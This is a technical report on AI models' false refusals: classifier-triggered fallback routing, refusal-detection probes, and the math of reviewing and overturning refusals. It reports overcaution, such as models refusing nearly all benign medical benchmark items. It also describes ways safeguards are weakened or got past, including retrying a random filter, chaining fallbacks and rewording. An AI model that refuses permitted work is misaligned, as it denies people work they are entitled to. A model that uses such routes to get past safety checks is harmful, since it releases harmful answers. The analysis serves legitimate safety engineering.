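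Adding a short instruction to the prompt may improve the probe. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, appended an instruction to classify the request, read the probe at the end of it, and then removed the instruction so that it could not affect the response. This raised the AUC by up to about 4 points on average on types of data that the probe had not seen in training. Asking the model to sort requests into meaningless classes "A" and "B" worked about as well as naming the classes "malicious" and "benign". The gain was small on the one model whose probe was already strong. Because the instruction changes the scores, the operator has to train and calibrate the probe with the instruction included.

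RISA could also be improved between the thresholds, where it preserves the first response and so lets an uncertain false refusal stand. Google DeepMind uses probes in its Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested a system in which a probe decided the clear cases and a language model judged the uncertain ones. The combination made fewer errors than the language model alone, at about one fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide. In a review step, the language model would need to judge only refusals with intermediate scores, which would be a small share of ordinary traffic.

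Kramár and colleagues also found that probes trained on short prompts often failed on long ones. RISA's safety tests used short, single requests. An operator whose product handles long conversations or documents should include them in both the training and the calibration data, because the fact that makes a request harmless may appear many pages before the last token.

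## Sending a refused request to another model

A model often refuses a request again after a verifier clears it. An operator can instead send the request to a fallback model. The main example is built into Anthropic's apps and API, which can transfer a request to another model when a classifier blocks it.

### A weaker answer instead of none

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added classifiers that stopped the model from answering many requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, handled those requests instead. The justification is that Fable 5 could give a malicious expert help that isn't available elsewhere, while Opus 4.8 could give much less. The same question can therefore be too risky for one model and acceptable for the other, so transferring a request can make sense even when the block was correct.

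When the classifier flags a harmless question by mistake, the question goes to the fallback model, just as an ambiguous one would. The user then gets a somewhat weaker answer instead of none.

A provider can also accept more mistaken refusals when each one does less harm. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably benign. The company made this safety margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

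### From the block to the answer

Suppose a coding assistant runs on Fable 5, and the cybersecurity classifier wrongly flags "How do I kill a Python process?" With server-side fallback, Anthropic's servers handle the retry:

1. The operator's code sends the question with a `fallbacks` parameter, which either says "default" or lists up to three models.
2. The classifier blocks the request. Without the parameter, the operator would now receive an empty response with the stop reason "refusal" and the category "cyber".
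3. The API sends the same request to the fallback model, here Opus 4.8, which has its own safeguards.
4. If Opus 4.8 answers, the operator receives a single response with an ordinary stop reason. The `model` field names Opus 4.8, and a marker in the content shows where the switch happened and which category caused it.
5. If a classifier blocks Opus 4.8 too, the API tries the next model on the list. When the list runs out, the operator receives the last refusal.

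A classifier can also stop a response partway through. If the system is streaming text to the user, the text already sent stays on the screen and the fallback model continues from it. The fallback model receives only that text, without the first model's thinking or unfinished tool calls. If the system isn't streaming, the API drops the partial text and the fallback model starts from the beginning.

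The flagged question remains in the conversation, so the classifier would probably block Fable 5 again on the next turn. To avoid this, the API stores which model answered for about an hour and sends later turns straight to that model, provided they also include the `fallbacks` parameter. Anthropic calls this sticky routing and warns that it's best-effort, so the operator's code must handle the API trying Fable 5 again at any time.

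Sticky routing prolongs the effect of a mistaken block. The programmer who asked about a Python process will get Opus 4.8 for the rest of that conversation, even for questions no classifier would flag. In Anthropic's own apps, the user sees a notice about the switch and can change back, but Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* warns that the classifier may fire again while the original message is still in the conversation. Editing that message before switching back often helps.

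### Which refusals trigger the transfer

As of late November 2026, Anthropic's documentation lists Fable 5 and 5.1, Opus 5 and 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 as the models with blocking classifiers. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes the same arrangement for the newest Fable model.

Only a classifier block triggers the fallback. If the model itself writes "I can't help with killing", the API returns that text, and the operator needs separate code to detect the refusal and forward the request. Rate limits, overloads and server errors on the first model don't trigger the fallback either.

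The destination depends on the model and the topic. These are the routes in Anthropic's apps:

| Blocked model | Cybersecurity request goes to | Biology request goes to |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | No fallback |

Opus 5 can take over Fable's biology requests but not its cybersecurity requests, because Opus 5 has its own classifiers that block those. On the API, the "default" setting also chooses the fallback model by category, but Anthropic doesn't publish the routes for each model, so the operator has to read the `model` field to see where a request went.

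According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories. A user can therefore trigger a block with an innocent question about a document that contains flagged material.

Requests blocked for asking a model to reproduce its internal reasoning have no recommended fallback. Anthropic lists a "scratchpad" section that the model fills in before answering as a common cause of these blocks. An operator who adds a long reasoning section to reduce the model's own refusals, as in the reason-first prompts described earlier, could therefore cause classifier blocks that no other model handles. The documentation allows requests for a short explanation, so asking the model to restate the user's question in one sentence is probably safer.

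### Where to run the retry

The operator can leave the retry to Anthropic's servers or run it in the product's own code:

| Method | Where it works | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|
| Server-side fallback | Claude API and Anthropic-managed Claude on Google Cloud | Adds the parameter to every request |
| Anthropic's code library | Any platform that offers the models | Sets the list of fallback models once per client and shares a record of the serving model across the conversation |
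| Custom code | Anywhere | Detects the stop reason, resends the request and keeps later turns on the new model |

Server-side fallback is the simplest choice where it's available. The "default" setting follows Anthropic's recommendations as they change, so the operator has no list to maintain. A named list is better for an operator who wants only models they have tested to answer. Anthropic must permit each named model as a fallback for the first model, and each must support every feature the request uses. Otherwise the API rejects the request at the start.

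Server-side fallback is not available for Haiku 5.5 or for batch jobs. After a batch finishes, the operator collects the refused items and submits them to another model.

The fallback model also needs spare capacity. If it's overloaded or has reached the operator's rate limit, the API returns the original refusal and may name a model to try directly. A product whose fallback rate limit is too low will therefore show more refusals at its busiest times.

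### Common mistakes

Resending a blocked request unchanged to the same model is a mistake because it usually triggers the same block. Small changes in form can change whether a request is blocked, but their effects are hard to predict. In *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026), Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifier blocked 44% of requests that contained a list of forty digits separated by spaces, but none when the same digits were written without spaces.

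Operators also leave the setting out of some requests. Bricken and colleagues point out that there is no account-wide switch, so every request must include the setting. Separate code often builds the requests for retry buttons, regenerated messages and calls that continue after a tool has run. An error handler that omits the setting fails on the requests most likely to need it.

When an agent starts other agents, the fallback setting doesn't carry over to the calls they make. If a classifier blocks one agent, only that agent moves to the fallback model. A single user turn can produce several refusals, so a limit of one retry per turn would leave some of them unhandled.

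A third mistake is to log the requested model instead of the one that answered. If answers from Opus 4.8 are logged under Fable 5, any quality measurement for Fable 5 that includes them is wrong. The `usage.iterations` field records every attempt and identifies the serving model. The marker in the content isn't enough, because turns that sticky routing sends directly to Opus 4.8 don't have one. Anthropic recommends counting refusals and fallback answers separately and raising an alert when the gap between them grows.

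Test software can hide the problem too. *Fallbacks*, a guide to the Inspect testing tool from the UK's AI Security Institute, explains that an unhandled refusal normally goes on to scoring and typically gets zero, so it looks the same as a failed task. Inspect can stop with an error instead, and it can record which model served each response. If the model runs on another company's cloud platform, Inspect warns the user and ignores the fallback setting.

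### Two studies with very different results

Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, tested coding agents on 89 command-line tasks under three levels of security restrictions. Each agent attempted each task three times at each level, for a total of 801 trials per agent. For Fable 5, the researchers declared Opus 4.8 as the fallback on every request, to match what an organization would deploy.

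Opus 4.8 served at least one response in 27.6% of the Fable 5 trials, or about 221. It served every response in 12.9% of trials and only some responses in the other 14.7%. Anthropic's figure for the same benchmark was 20.9% of trials. Opus 4.8 served 29.9% of all requests in the Fable 5 trials.

In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) gave Fable 5 the 1,122 cases in RareBench, a test in which the model reads a list of symptoms and suggests rare diseases. Fable 5 refused 1,115 of them. The researchers counted 1,945 refusals across eight medical tests, and each of those responses named Fable 5 as the serving model. They concluded that the fallback described in Anthropic's announcement was not operating.

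The per-request setting probably explains this. Automatic switching is on by default in Anthropic's apps, but Anthropic states that API customers must configure it and will otherwise receive the refusal. Okonkwo and colleagues used the API, and their account of the method mentions no fallback setting. Davidovich and colleagues included one in every request. The setting explains only what happened after a block. How often the classifiers fired depended on the content, because Fable 5's launch classifiers covered most biology, while the coding tasks only sometimes looked like cyberattacks.

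Opus 4.8 refused none of the RareBench cases, so a fallback to it would probably have produced an answer to all of them. It ranked the correct disease first in 27.4% of cases, compared with 0.36% for Fable 5 when refusals count as failures. Rewording the request was much less effective. When Okonkwo and colleagues removed the sentence that described the model as a clinical support system and retried the 1,115 refused cases, Fable 5 still refused 1,011 of them.

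When two models are both good at a task, one can answer the questions the other refuses with little loss of accuracy. On MedQA, a set of 1,273 medical licensing questions, Fable 5 refused 222 questions and got 96.6% of the rest right, for an overall score of 79.7%. Opus 4.8 scored 95.0% on the full set. If it had done equally well on the 222 refused questions, the two models together would have scored about 96%.

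The coding study also shows the benefit of the fallback. Every Anthropic refusal that reached an agent ended its trial, so the classifiers could have ended about 221 Fable 5 trials without the fallback, but refusals ended only seven. Refusals ended 39 of the 801 trials with Opus 5, for which Davidovich and colleagues mention no fallback.

*GlobeBench* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, 2026) also counts refusals as failures. In its 1,632 tasks, a model has to predict how a program, database or game will respond to an action. Fable 5 refused 1,309 of them, nearly all because of the cybersecurity safeguards, and passed 7.3% of all the tasks. The older Opus 4.8 had no such refusals and passed 20.0%. Fable 5 passed about 37% of the 323 tasks it didn't refuse, though these may have been easier. Sending the refused tasks to Opus 4.8 would have given a combined score of roughly 23%, if Opus 4.8 had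 passed them at its average rate.

None of these block rates represents ordinary use. At launch, Anthropic reported that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes both correct and mistaken blocks. It also includes users who never mention biology or security, so an operator whose customers are hospital staff or security engineers should expect a much higher rate.

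### When the fallback model refuses as well

A fallback model can make the same mistake as the first. In the study by Davidovich and colleagues, every Claude model tested refused a protein design task. The Fable 5 trials still ended in refusals even though the fallback had moved all the requests to Opus 4.8. Related models may share training data and safeguards, so a fallback list made up of them is less useful than its length suggests.

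*EnigmaForge* (2026), a benchmark of logic puzzles hidden in stories, shows how much the choice of model can matter. Content filters blocked Fable 5.1 on 585 of 600 attempts and Opus 5 on 176 attempts, so Opus 5 would have been an unreliable fallback for these puzzles. Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did not have this problem.

An operator could therefore extend the chain until some model answers, but this weakens protection against harmful requests. If the system forwards every refusal, a request ends in a refusal only when all the models refuse it:

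$$P(\text{chain refuses}) = P(\text{all models refuse}) \le \min_i P(\text{model } i \text{ refuses})$$

The chain is meant to reduce false refusals, and its false refusal rate can't be higher than that of its most permissive model. But the same limit applies to its correct refusal rate. If the first model refuses 99% of harmful requests and the second refuses 90%, the chain refuses at most 90%.

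Anthropic's system limits harm by transferring requests to less capable models with safeguards suited to their abilities. An operator who forwards refused requests to an equally capable model with looser safeguards lacks this protection and needs to check the requests for harm before transferring them.

### Repairing the classifier

A fallback leaves the mistaken block in place. A more accurate classifier removes it, and the user gets the stronger model's answer.

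Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked, then spent several weeks narrowing the classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the steps. Anthropic rewrote the rules that separate allowed from restricted content, describing benign uses in detail, and asked internal and external experts to comment. It then used the rules to produce new training data, retrained the classifier, and checked that the new version still generally caught harmful and dual-use requests.

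In Anthropic's tests, the August 2026 update reduced biology fallbacks by about 85%. Fable 5 itself could respond to the requests that no longer fell back, which matters most for questions that Opus answers poorly. Okonkwo and colleagues describe Opus 4.8 as the fallback for biology, as it was at launch, so their refusal rates probably reflect the older classifier.

The 85% figure covers all biology fallbacks, without separating out the mistaken ones. The announcement also gives no matching figure for harmful requests, so the size of any loss in protection is unknown. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5.

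Only the provider can make this repair, and its changes can also cause more benign requests to be blocked. In June 2026, Anthropic added a cybersecurity classifier after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The classifier blocked that technique in more than 99% of cases, but Anthropic acknowledged that it also flagged more benign requests during routine coding and debugging. Operators would have seen more blocks without having changed their own code. A fallback already in place sends newly blocked requests to another model, so fewer go unanswered.

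Providers can also check a flagged request again before acting on the flag. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes a probe in Opus 5 that screens every request and passes any it flags to a second check. Cybersecurity requests to Opus 5 fall back to another model less often than those to Fable 5, but Opus 5's narrower restrictions may explain this better than the design of the check.

Customers whose legitimate work regularly triggers the classifiers can apply to Anthropic's verification programs, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences. Both give approved organizations access with adjusted safeguards. A security company would likely find this more useful than a fallback, which would send most of its work to the weaker model.

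### OpenAI, Google and custom routes

In the study by Davidovich and colleagues, OpenAI's safety system cut off responses to suspected cybersecurity requests with a message that the content had been flagged. OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, then reconnected and tried the same model again instead of switching to another. This happened in 43 of the 801 trials with GPT-5.6 Sol. The retry allowed 25 of those trials to run to the end, and 23 of the 25 passed.

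Retrying on the same model worked here because the flagging was partly random. It cut off some attempts at a task and let identical ones through. Anthropic's advice against resubmitting therefore doesn't apply to every provider. But retrying can get a harmful request past a random filter too. OpenAI's message also directs the customer to Trusted Access for Cyber, a program that gives verified security professionals a more permissive service.

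A custom fallback can send a refused request to another company's model. *TutorCaseBench* (2026), a benchmark for tutoring systems, used Google's Gemini to process descriptions of students with challenging behavior. Its code retried a failed call up to five times and then switched to an OpenAI model. Gemini's safety filter blocked one of 518 student categories, possibly because it combined a young child, a disability and severe distress. GPT-5.5 completed that item. The code for such a transfer can be simple, though a single case can't establish how often it works.

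Open routing methods such as FrugalGPT and RouteLLM choose between models to balance performance against cost. To use such a router for false refusals, an operator would have to add a refusal detector and, preferably, a verifier. In RISA's experiments with Qwen3-4B on OR-Bench, the system fixed 19% of the false refusals. If a different model had answered 90% of the requests that the verifier cleared, the system would have fixed about 71%. The 90% is an assumption, because RISA's experiments didn't include a second model. Any harmful requests that the verifier wrongly cleared would also go to the second model, which might well answer them.

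## When a second harm judgment can be trusted

Suppose a model refuses "How do I kill a Python process?" and the system asks the same model to judge the question again. The second judgment can be better only if it uses something the first pass left out, such as information the model already had about the request or a fact from outside the prompt.

### A model can refuse what it rates as harmless

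Some evidence suggests that models hold unused information of this kind. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared a model's hidden states at the last token of the user's request and slightly later, after the fixed formatting tokens that open the model's turn. At the first position, the states grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful, and at the second they grouped by whether the model was about to refuse. A falsely refused request could therefore look like a harmless request at the first position and like a refused one at the second.

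The researchers then shifted the hidden states of harmless requests toward "harmful" or toward "refuse". Either shift could make the model refuse. Their forum summary, also titled *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, reports the model's answers when they added the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" Shifting toward "harmful" changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while shifting toward "refuse" generally left it at "No".

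This result is the best argument for reconsideration prompts, because they use almost the same question. But the researchers created the tendency to refuse artificially. In an ordinary false refusal, the harm judgment itself may be wrong, and the model would then repeat the error.

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) also suggests that an explicit harm judgment uses more of what the model represents about a request than refusal does. In the open model OLMo-3, copying parts of the internal state between matched requests had about two thirds of the full effect on an explicit harm judgment, but only about a quarter on refusal. Other models may differ, because OLMo-3's refusals depend only weakly on how harmful the intent is.

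Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tested the separation on 15 open models. They used requests on which two models, A and B, disagreed, so that one refused and the other answered. Let $\pi_A$ be the probability that A's internal harm score is higher for a request A refused than for one A answered, and define $\pi_B$ in the same way. Then

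$$\Pi = \pi_A + \pi_B - 1$$

If the two scores reflect only a shared judgment of the request, Π is zero, because B answered every request that A refused. If each score follows its own model's decision, Π is positive. The median Π was 0.04 for harm scores taken at the end of the request and 0.23 for those taken just before the response. Replacing the harm score with the models' probability of opening with a refusal gave 0.45. The earlier harm score is therefore largely independent of the decision to refuse.

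It was also most useful on requests like the Python question. Mishra and colleagues used harmless instructions in which one or two words sounded violent or criminal. They set a probe's threshold so that it flagged as many of these instructions as the model refused. At that threshold, the probe caught 47 percentage points more of the harmful prompts than the model's refusals did. This took 2,000 training examples of each kind, and the probe then flagged 59% of harmless jailbreak-style requests, while the models refused only 4% of them.

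### Why the second pass may repeat the mistake

Both passes use the same weights, so whatever safety training taught the model about "kill" affects both. In six of the 15 models, most of which refuse often, even the earlier harm score tended to be higher for harmless requests the model refused. This held when Mishra and colleagues compared only requests that the other models refused equally often. For these six models, some false refusals probably start with a mistaken harm judgment, and asking about harm would not correct them.

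One harmless request asked for synonyms of "happy" to "murder" in an essay. Gemma-3-12B refused it although the earlier internal score had not flagged it, so a second look could have helped. Llama-3-8B answered it although its earlier score had flagged it. An operator who trusted that score over the model's behavior would have replaced Llama's correct answer with a refusal.

Changes in wording also easily distorted the earlier score. Zhao and colleagues built a detector, Latent Guard, from that score. In every model tested, it ranked reworded prompts less accurately than a simple classifier based on word counts. At the same number of false alarms, Latent Guard caught 23% of the harmful prompts and the models' refusals caught 32%.

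These results also bear on RISA, whose probe ranks requests very accurately but whose results on false refusals were mixed. The probe reads the last token of the prompt, where the decision to refuse is strongest, so it might just repeat that decision. Training on labeled examples of harm reduces this risk. Mishra and colleagues found that probes trained on 500 or more examples of each kind depended little on the decision, and RISA's were trained on nearly 600.

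Neither pass can use a fact that isn't in the prompt. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, writes the correct harm label as a function of three things:

$$H = h(T, I, C)$$

Whether a request is harmful can depend on the user's intent and the context, such as whether the user has permission, as well as on the text. An analyst may want to study a malicious program for an authorized investigation, while a criminal may want to adapt it for an attack, and their requests can use much the same vocabulary. If the prompt doesn't mention the analyst's permission, rereading it won't reveal that permission.

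A repeat request can also suggest that the user or operator wants an answer, and the model may comply for that reason without having changed its judgment of harm. Models do sometimes comply with a follow-up request after refusing, although *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* found that an earlier refusal has opposite effects in different model families. Rephrasing can also make models answer more unsafe prompts.

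### How well models predict their own refusals

Asking a model for an explicit judgment could expose many false refusals if its judgments often differed from its behavior. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) offers indirect evidence on how often the two differ. The study used 300 base requests on ten sensitive topics, at five levels from clearly safe to clearly harmful, and two paraphrases of each. A model first predicted whether it would refuse a request and rated its confidence from 1 to 5, then received the same request in a fresh conversation.

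Gondil grouped the requests by how often the model refused their different versions. The table shows how often the prediction was right.

| Model | All requests | Refused 0–20% of the time | Refused 20–40% | Refused 60–80% | Refused 80–100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7% | 98.8% | 77.8% | 78.8% | 96.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0% | 93.8% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% | 96.4% | 66.0% | 69.1% | 95.8% |
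| Llama 3.1 405B | 80.0% | 68.7% | 55.6% | 66.7% | 98.9% |

Near the boundary, accuracy fell to between 56% and 79%, and even these figures overstate the models' ability to predict refusals. If a model refuses one of three versions of a request, always predicting that it will answer is correct 67% of the time. GPT-5.2 did about as well as this baseline. The boundary groups are also small, with only 18 cases for Llama.

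The direction of the errors matters for a review step. Sonnet 4 predicted a refusal and then answered 60 times, but it predicted an answer and then refused only three times. Asking for its prediction would therefore have flagged almost none of its refusals. GPT-5.2 predicted an answer and then refused 55 times, so the same question would have flagged more of its refusals. The study tested whether models can predict their behavior, not whether the behavior was right, so some of those refusals may have been correct.

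Llama's low overall accuracy has a different cause. Gondil measured how well each model separated the requests it would refuse from those it would answer:

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false alarm rate})$$

The hit rate is the share of actual refusals that the model predicted, and the false alarm rate is the share of answered requests for which it predicted a refusal. The function *z* converts each rate to a position on the normal curve. Llama's *d′* was 3.29, slightly above Sonnet 4.5's 3.25, but Llama predicted refusal far too readily. An operator could correct this bias by changing the threshold if the model gave a usable score, but that wouldn't restore the ability to tell requests apart near the boundary, where *d′* fell to between 0.5 and 2.1.

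A model's stated confidence did not always reveal its errors. Sonnet 4.5 was right 98.3% of the time when it gave the highest confidence, which it did for 85% of requests. But GPT-5.2 gave the highest confidence for 80% of its errors. Errors were most common on requests labeled "likely harmful", where an operator would least want to overturn a refusal by mistake.

### What overturning does to the totals

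The value of a second judgment depends on how many harmful and harmless requests it receives. In an invented example, a system handles 100,000 requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. The first pass refuses 950 of the harmful requests and 990 of the harmless ones. The review step overturns 80% of the false refusals and 2% of the correct ones.

| Outcome | Before review | After review |
|---|---|---|
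| Harmless requests refused | 990 | 198 |
| Harmful requests answered | 50 | 69 |
| False refusal rate | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| Correct refusal rate | 95.0% | 93.1% |

The review reverses the refusals of 792 harmless requests and 19 harmful ones. The correct refusal rate falls by only 1.9 percentage points, but the number of harmful answers rises by 38%, from 50 to 69.

A general formula shows what determines this exchange. Let *F* be the number of false refusals, *C* the number of correct refusals, and $r_F$ and $r_C$ the shares of each that the review overturns. Then

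$$\frac{\text{harmless requests freed}}{\text{harmful requests released}} = \frac{F}{C} \times \frac{r_F}{r_C}$$

Here the ratio is about 42. The review is worthwhile if one additional harmful answer does less damage than 42 false refusals. That may be true for mild insults but is plainly false for instructions that could help someone kill many people. An operator might therefore allow the review for some topics and exclude others.

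The result is very sensitive to $r_C$. In the next table, the review still overturns 80% of the false refusals.

| Correct refusals overturned | Harmful requests released | Total harmful answers | Harmless requests freed per harmful one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 60 | 83 |
| 2% | 19 | 69 | 42 |
| 5% | 48 | 98 | 17 |
| 10% | 95 | 145 | 8 |

An error rate of just over 5% in the review doubles the number of harmful answers. The same error rate causes a larger proportional increase when the first pass is better. If the first pass had refused 990 of the harmful requests, a 2% error rate in the review would have roughly tripled the harmful answers, from 10 to about 30.

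### Accuracy and the limit that matters

A second judgment can be more accurate overall and still be a poor basis for overturning refusals. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning's Razor*, compared classifiers with and without written reasoning before the verdict. One was a version of Llama-3-8B that they had fine-tuned to label requests and responses as safe or unsafe. These are its averages over nine test sets:

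| Measure | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 80.6% | 76.9% |
| Unsafe items caught when at most 1% of safe items are flagged | 13.8% | 40.0% |

Reasoning raised accuracy by about four points but cut recall at the strict limit by almost two thirds, because it pushed scores toward the extremes, even for items the classifier got wrong. A threshold can't separate wrong verdicts from right ones when both are equally confident. In one example, the classifier began its reasoning by giving a harmless request for a video script about making money with AI tools a 9% probability of being unsafe. After scams and vulnerable people came up in the reasoning, the probability rose to 99%.

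The 1% limit in this study is the one that a blocking filter needs, because it protects harmless requests from being flagged. A step that overturns refusals needs a limit on the other error:

$$\text{Blocking: } P(\text{flagged} \mid \text{harmless}) \le 1\%$$

$$\text{Overturning: } P(\text{cleared} \mid \text{harmful, already refused}) \le 2\%$$

The overturning limit depends on harmful requests with unusually low harm scores, which don't affect the blocking limit. Chegini and colleagues didn't measure how many harmless requests a classifier could clear under such a limit, but they found that reasoning produced more extreme scores for both safe and unsafe items. Reasoning could therefore produce confident "safe" verdicts on harmful requests, so an operator shouldn't assume that it helps here.

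The default threshold does not solve the problem. With reasoning, the fine-tuned classifier missed 23% of unsafe items and flagged 15% of safe ones. If it had the same error rates on the refusals in the example, it would release about 839 harmless requests and about 219 harmful ones, raising the total number of harmful answers from 50 to 269. This increase could not be predicted from the classifier's 81% accuracy alone. The real figures would probably differ, because harmful requests that a model has already refused tend to be the more obvious ones.

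An operator can average the judge's scores from a run with reasoning and a run without it, which kept the benefits of both in the study's tests on detecting unsupported answers. With the reasoning model QwQ-32B, the average caught 58% of these answers at the 1% limit, compared with 39% with reasoning alone and 52% without it. The operator should also take the score from the probability of the verdict token where possible, rather than asking the model to state its confidence. On the safety tests without reasoning, QwQ-32B caught 31% of unsafe items at the 1% limit with token probabilities and 10% with stated confidence.

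Schwarz's experiment tests more directly whether a second judgment can do what overturning a refusal requires, which is to tell harmful requests from legitimate ones on the same topic. He trained probes on five models to separate broadly harmful requests from ordinary ones, and set each threshold to catch about 95% of the harmful requests. He then applied the probes to 70 pairs of requests, each with one harmful and one legitimate request on the same topic. The probes still caught 94–100% of the harmful requests, but they also flagged 69–99% of the legitimate ones.

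A review step with these probes would clear only 1–31% of such legitimate requests. In the example, it would clear the requests of between 14 and 311 people instead of 792. The probes flagged few of the safe XSTest prompts, so the problem is requests that share a topic with real harm, like the shopkeeper's question about shoplifting. Training on matched pairs restored the distinction between harmful and legitimate requests in the three models where Schwarz tried it.

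### How shared errors change the result

If two judgments fail on the same requests, the second corrects less than its accuracy suggests. Suppose each judgment, taken alone, wrongly refuses a share *p* of harmless requests and wrongly clears a share *q* of harmful ones. Let φ be the correlation between their errors, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 means that both always err together. The share of harmless requests on which both err is then

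$$p^2 + \varphi\,p(1-p)$$

Dividing by *p* gives the chance that the second judgment repeats a false refusal. The same calculation for harmful requests gives the chance that it wrongly clears a correct one. The two overturn rates are

$$r_F = (1-p)(1-\varphi), \qquad r_C = q(1-\varphi)$$

With the first-pass error rates from the example, *p* is 1% and *q* is 5%:

| Correlation of errors | Harmless requests freed | Harmful requests released | Total harmful answers |
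|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 980 | 48 | 98 |
| 0.2 | 784 | 38 | 88 |
| 0.43 | 559 | 27 | 77 |
| 0.8 | 196 | 10 | 60 |

Shared errors reduce the benefit and the harm by the same factor, so a second pass that mostly agrees with the first has little effect on either. This fits RISA's results with Qwen3-4B. The ratio stays at about 21 harmless requests per harmful one in every row. To reach the 42 in the original example, the second judgment has to recognize harmful requests better than the first, not just differ from it.

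The correlation may also differ between harmless and harmful requests. The word "kill" might trigger the same false refusal in both passes, while being asked again might make the model more willing to answer harmful requests it had refused. With a correlation of 0.8 for harmless requests and 0.2 for harmful ones, the review would release 196 harmless requests and 38 harmful ones, a ratio of about five to one. A reconsideration prompt that urges the model to answer is likely to shift the result in this direction.

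The value of 0.43 in the table comes from *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026), which tested safety checks on AI agents' actions. Two model judges each missed 10.5% of dangerous actions, and 5.2% were missed by both. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed only 1.1%. A set of fixed rules and one judge made nearly independent errors. Two passes of the same model probably share more errors than two different models do.

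Using several models doesn't remove the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often agreed even when both were wrong, and that accurate models did so more. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a test of legal knowledge, a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. An operator who replaces one good judge with a vote may therefore get a worse result.

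### What an independent judge adds

A separately trained guard model's harm judgment doesn't depend on the answering model's decision to refuse. In Mishra and colleagues' tests, Llama Guard 3 caught 40% of the reworded harmful prompts, compared with 32% for the answering models' own refusals at the same false alarm rate. It also did better than Latent Guard on all 15 models.

Separate training doesn't make a guard fully independent. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, tested seven safety monitors, including guard models and probes. In 15 of the 21 pairs, the monitors missed the same requests more often than expected by chance, and combining them helped little. Both the monitors and the answering model tended to treat blunt wording as a sign of harm.

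This is partly good news for a review step that overturns refusals. The step receives only refused requests, and the monitors caught a larger share of the harmful requests that the model refused than of those it answered. Harmful requests that both the model and the guard miss never reach the review.

The operator still needs to choose the guard's threshold specifically for overturning refusals. Karne set each monitor to flag 1% of ordinary harmless requests. Guards at this setting flagged at most 4% of the safe XSTest prompts, so they would clear nearly all false refusals of that kind. But on plainly worded harmful requests that the model had refused, the four text guards caught only 78–91%. If the operator overturned every refusal that the guard did not flag, 9–22% of the correct refusals would be overturned too, releasing between 86 and 209 harmful requests in the example. A threshold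 that flags more requests would release fewer harmful ones but leave more false refusals in place.

A guard may also return no verdict, as the judge model did for 34 of 800 items in *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), a study of refusals in English and Somali. When this happens, the review step should keep the original refusal.

### What facts about the user add

A better judge improves $r_F/r_C$ in the exchange formula. Reliable facts about the user can improve $F/C$, the number of false refusals for each correct one. Suppose an operator applies the review only to verified security staff, and this group has one tenth as many correct refusals for each false one. At the same overturn rates, the review would release about 417 harmless requests for each harmful one, compared with 42 before.

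Context can also improve the judgment of a single request. If the operator knows that the company has authorized an analyst to examine a malicious program, the judge can take this into account. The permission should cover the requested action, because permission to analyze the program doesn't justify helping someone spread it.

A user who wants a harmful answer can invent a purpose, so a role that the operator has verified is stronger evidence than a statement in the prompt. If the operator hasn't verified a role, asking the user why they want the answer can still settle an ambiguous request, as long as the judge also considers what the answer would enable if the explanation were false.

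## What review adds in latency and cost

A review step that runs only after a refusal leaves most requests alone, but something still has to check every response to find the refusals. The average added time is therefore

$$\text{average added time} = d + s \times t$$

where *d* is the detection time, *s* is the share of requests reviewed and *t* is the duration of one review. If a verifier decides which refusals to retry, the review has two parts:

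$$t = v + c \times g$$

Here *v* is the verifier's time, *c* is the share of refusals it clears and *g* is the time the model takes to write a second response.

Searching for fixed phrases takes almost no time, so *d* matters mainly when the detector is a model. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) gives timings for a small classifier that outputs a single token, "allow" or "block". Excluding network delays, the median call took 19–25 ms and the 90th-percentile call took 57–61 ms. The classifier wasn't built to detect refusals, but a refusal classifier of that kind should take about as long.

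The classifier can add more to average latency than the reviews do. If 1% of requests go to review and each review takes 2.5 seconds, the reviews add an average of 25 ms per request, about the same as the classifier. On a product that refuses fewer than 1% of requests, the classifier accounts for most of the average added delay.

### RISA's timings

Chang and colleagues timed RISA, their verifier-based system, on 400 safety prompts per model. The last column is the added time divided by the share of responses regenerated.

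| Model | Average time without RISA | Added by RISA | Prompts regenerated | Added time per regeneration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 764 ms | 33 ms | 5% | about 670 ms |
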